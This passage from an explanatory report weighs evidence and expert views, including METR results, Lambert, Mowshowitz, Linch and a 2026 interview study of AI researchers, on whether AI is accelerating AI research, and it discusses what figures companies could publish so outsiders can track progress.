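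Lambert's main reason is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on a fixed test by trying one change after another. But the best researchers make many ideas work together, and a change that improves one of a model's abilities may damage another. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful one, lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. In the shadow evaluations, agents could do the engineering but not answer the research questions, which supports this view.

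Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. METR's results are compatible with that if the index is now rising at a steady but faster rate than before. But even a steady rise on this index is fast, because each point is equivalent to having a roughly constant percentage more AI workers. Linear progress in Lambert's sense could therefore bring very large changes within a few years.

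The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that the acceleration is hard to see in public models because companies keep their strongest models for their own use. Someone looking only at released models could see one jump in 2026 and otherwise no change in pace, but the unreleased models continue the faster trend. He also points out that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Tadepalli uses, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. If informed forecasters were too cautious, their doubts about the next year deserve less weight. Mowshowitz quotes a projection in which AI leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

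In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) disputes the claim that research is too open-ended to automate. Today's models have already sped up AI research a great deal but still can't run a medium-sized internet business. Linch infers that AI research must be more like mathematics, with clear problems and checkable answers, than like running a business. If so, agents might drive most of the progress without acquiring the broad judgement that Lambert thinks they need.

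This is a good argument, but METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, where checkable research would help most. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from "broad" ones that matter across the economy, and note that narrow abilities could accelerate without broad ones. Linch also suggests that a doubling this year may lead to a fourfold speed-up and then an eightfold one. On Cotra's assumptions, each of those steps would need roughly five times as much research labour as the one before. More cautiously, Linch thinks superhuman AI could arrive as early as 2028 or 2029 even if the doubling was a single jump.

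### What AI researchers expect and what outsiders need to know

AI researchers disagree along similar lines. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, just before the faster period that METR identified. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

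Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Both groups have incentives to hold these views. Company researchers see unreleased results, but their employers depend on investors who want to hear about rapid progress. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crank. The sample may also exaggerate interest in the subject, because only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part.

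Fifteen of the 25 researchers interviewed distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. The shadow evaluations a year later found much the same division between ideas and execution. The researchers mentioned compute most often as a limit, in 11 interviews, followed by data in five.

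Field and colleagues also asked researchers what evidence would change their minds. One suggested looking for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, which Cotra estimates it does at Anthropic today. Others would watch how long a task AI can complete alone, or whether companies stop releasing their most capable models. Seventeen of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep such models to themselves, which would make outside measurement harder as it became more important.

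Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish to help settle the matter. The most useful would be how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With several years of these figures, outsiders could see whether each gain in AI ability adds more to research than the last, and how much of the speed-up comes from extra chips. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic did not let METR publish them.
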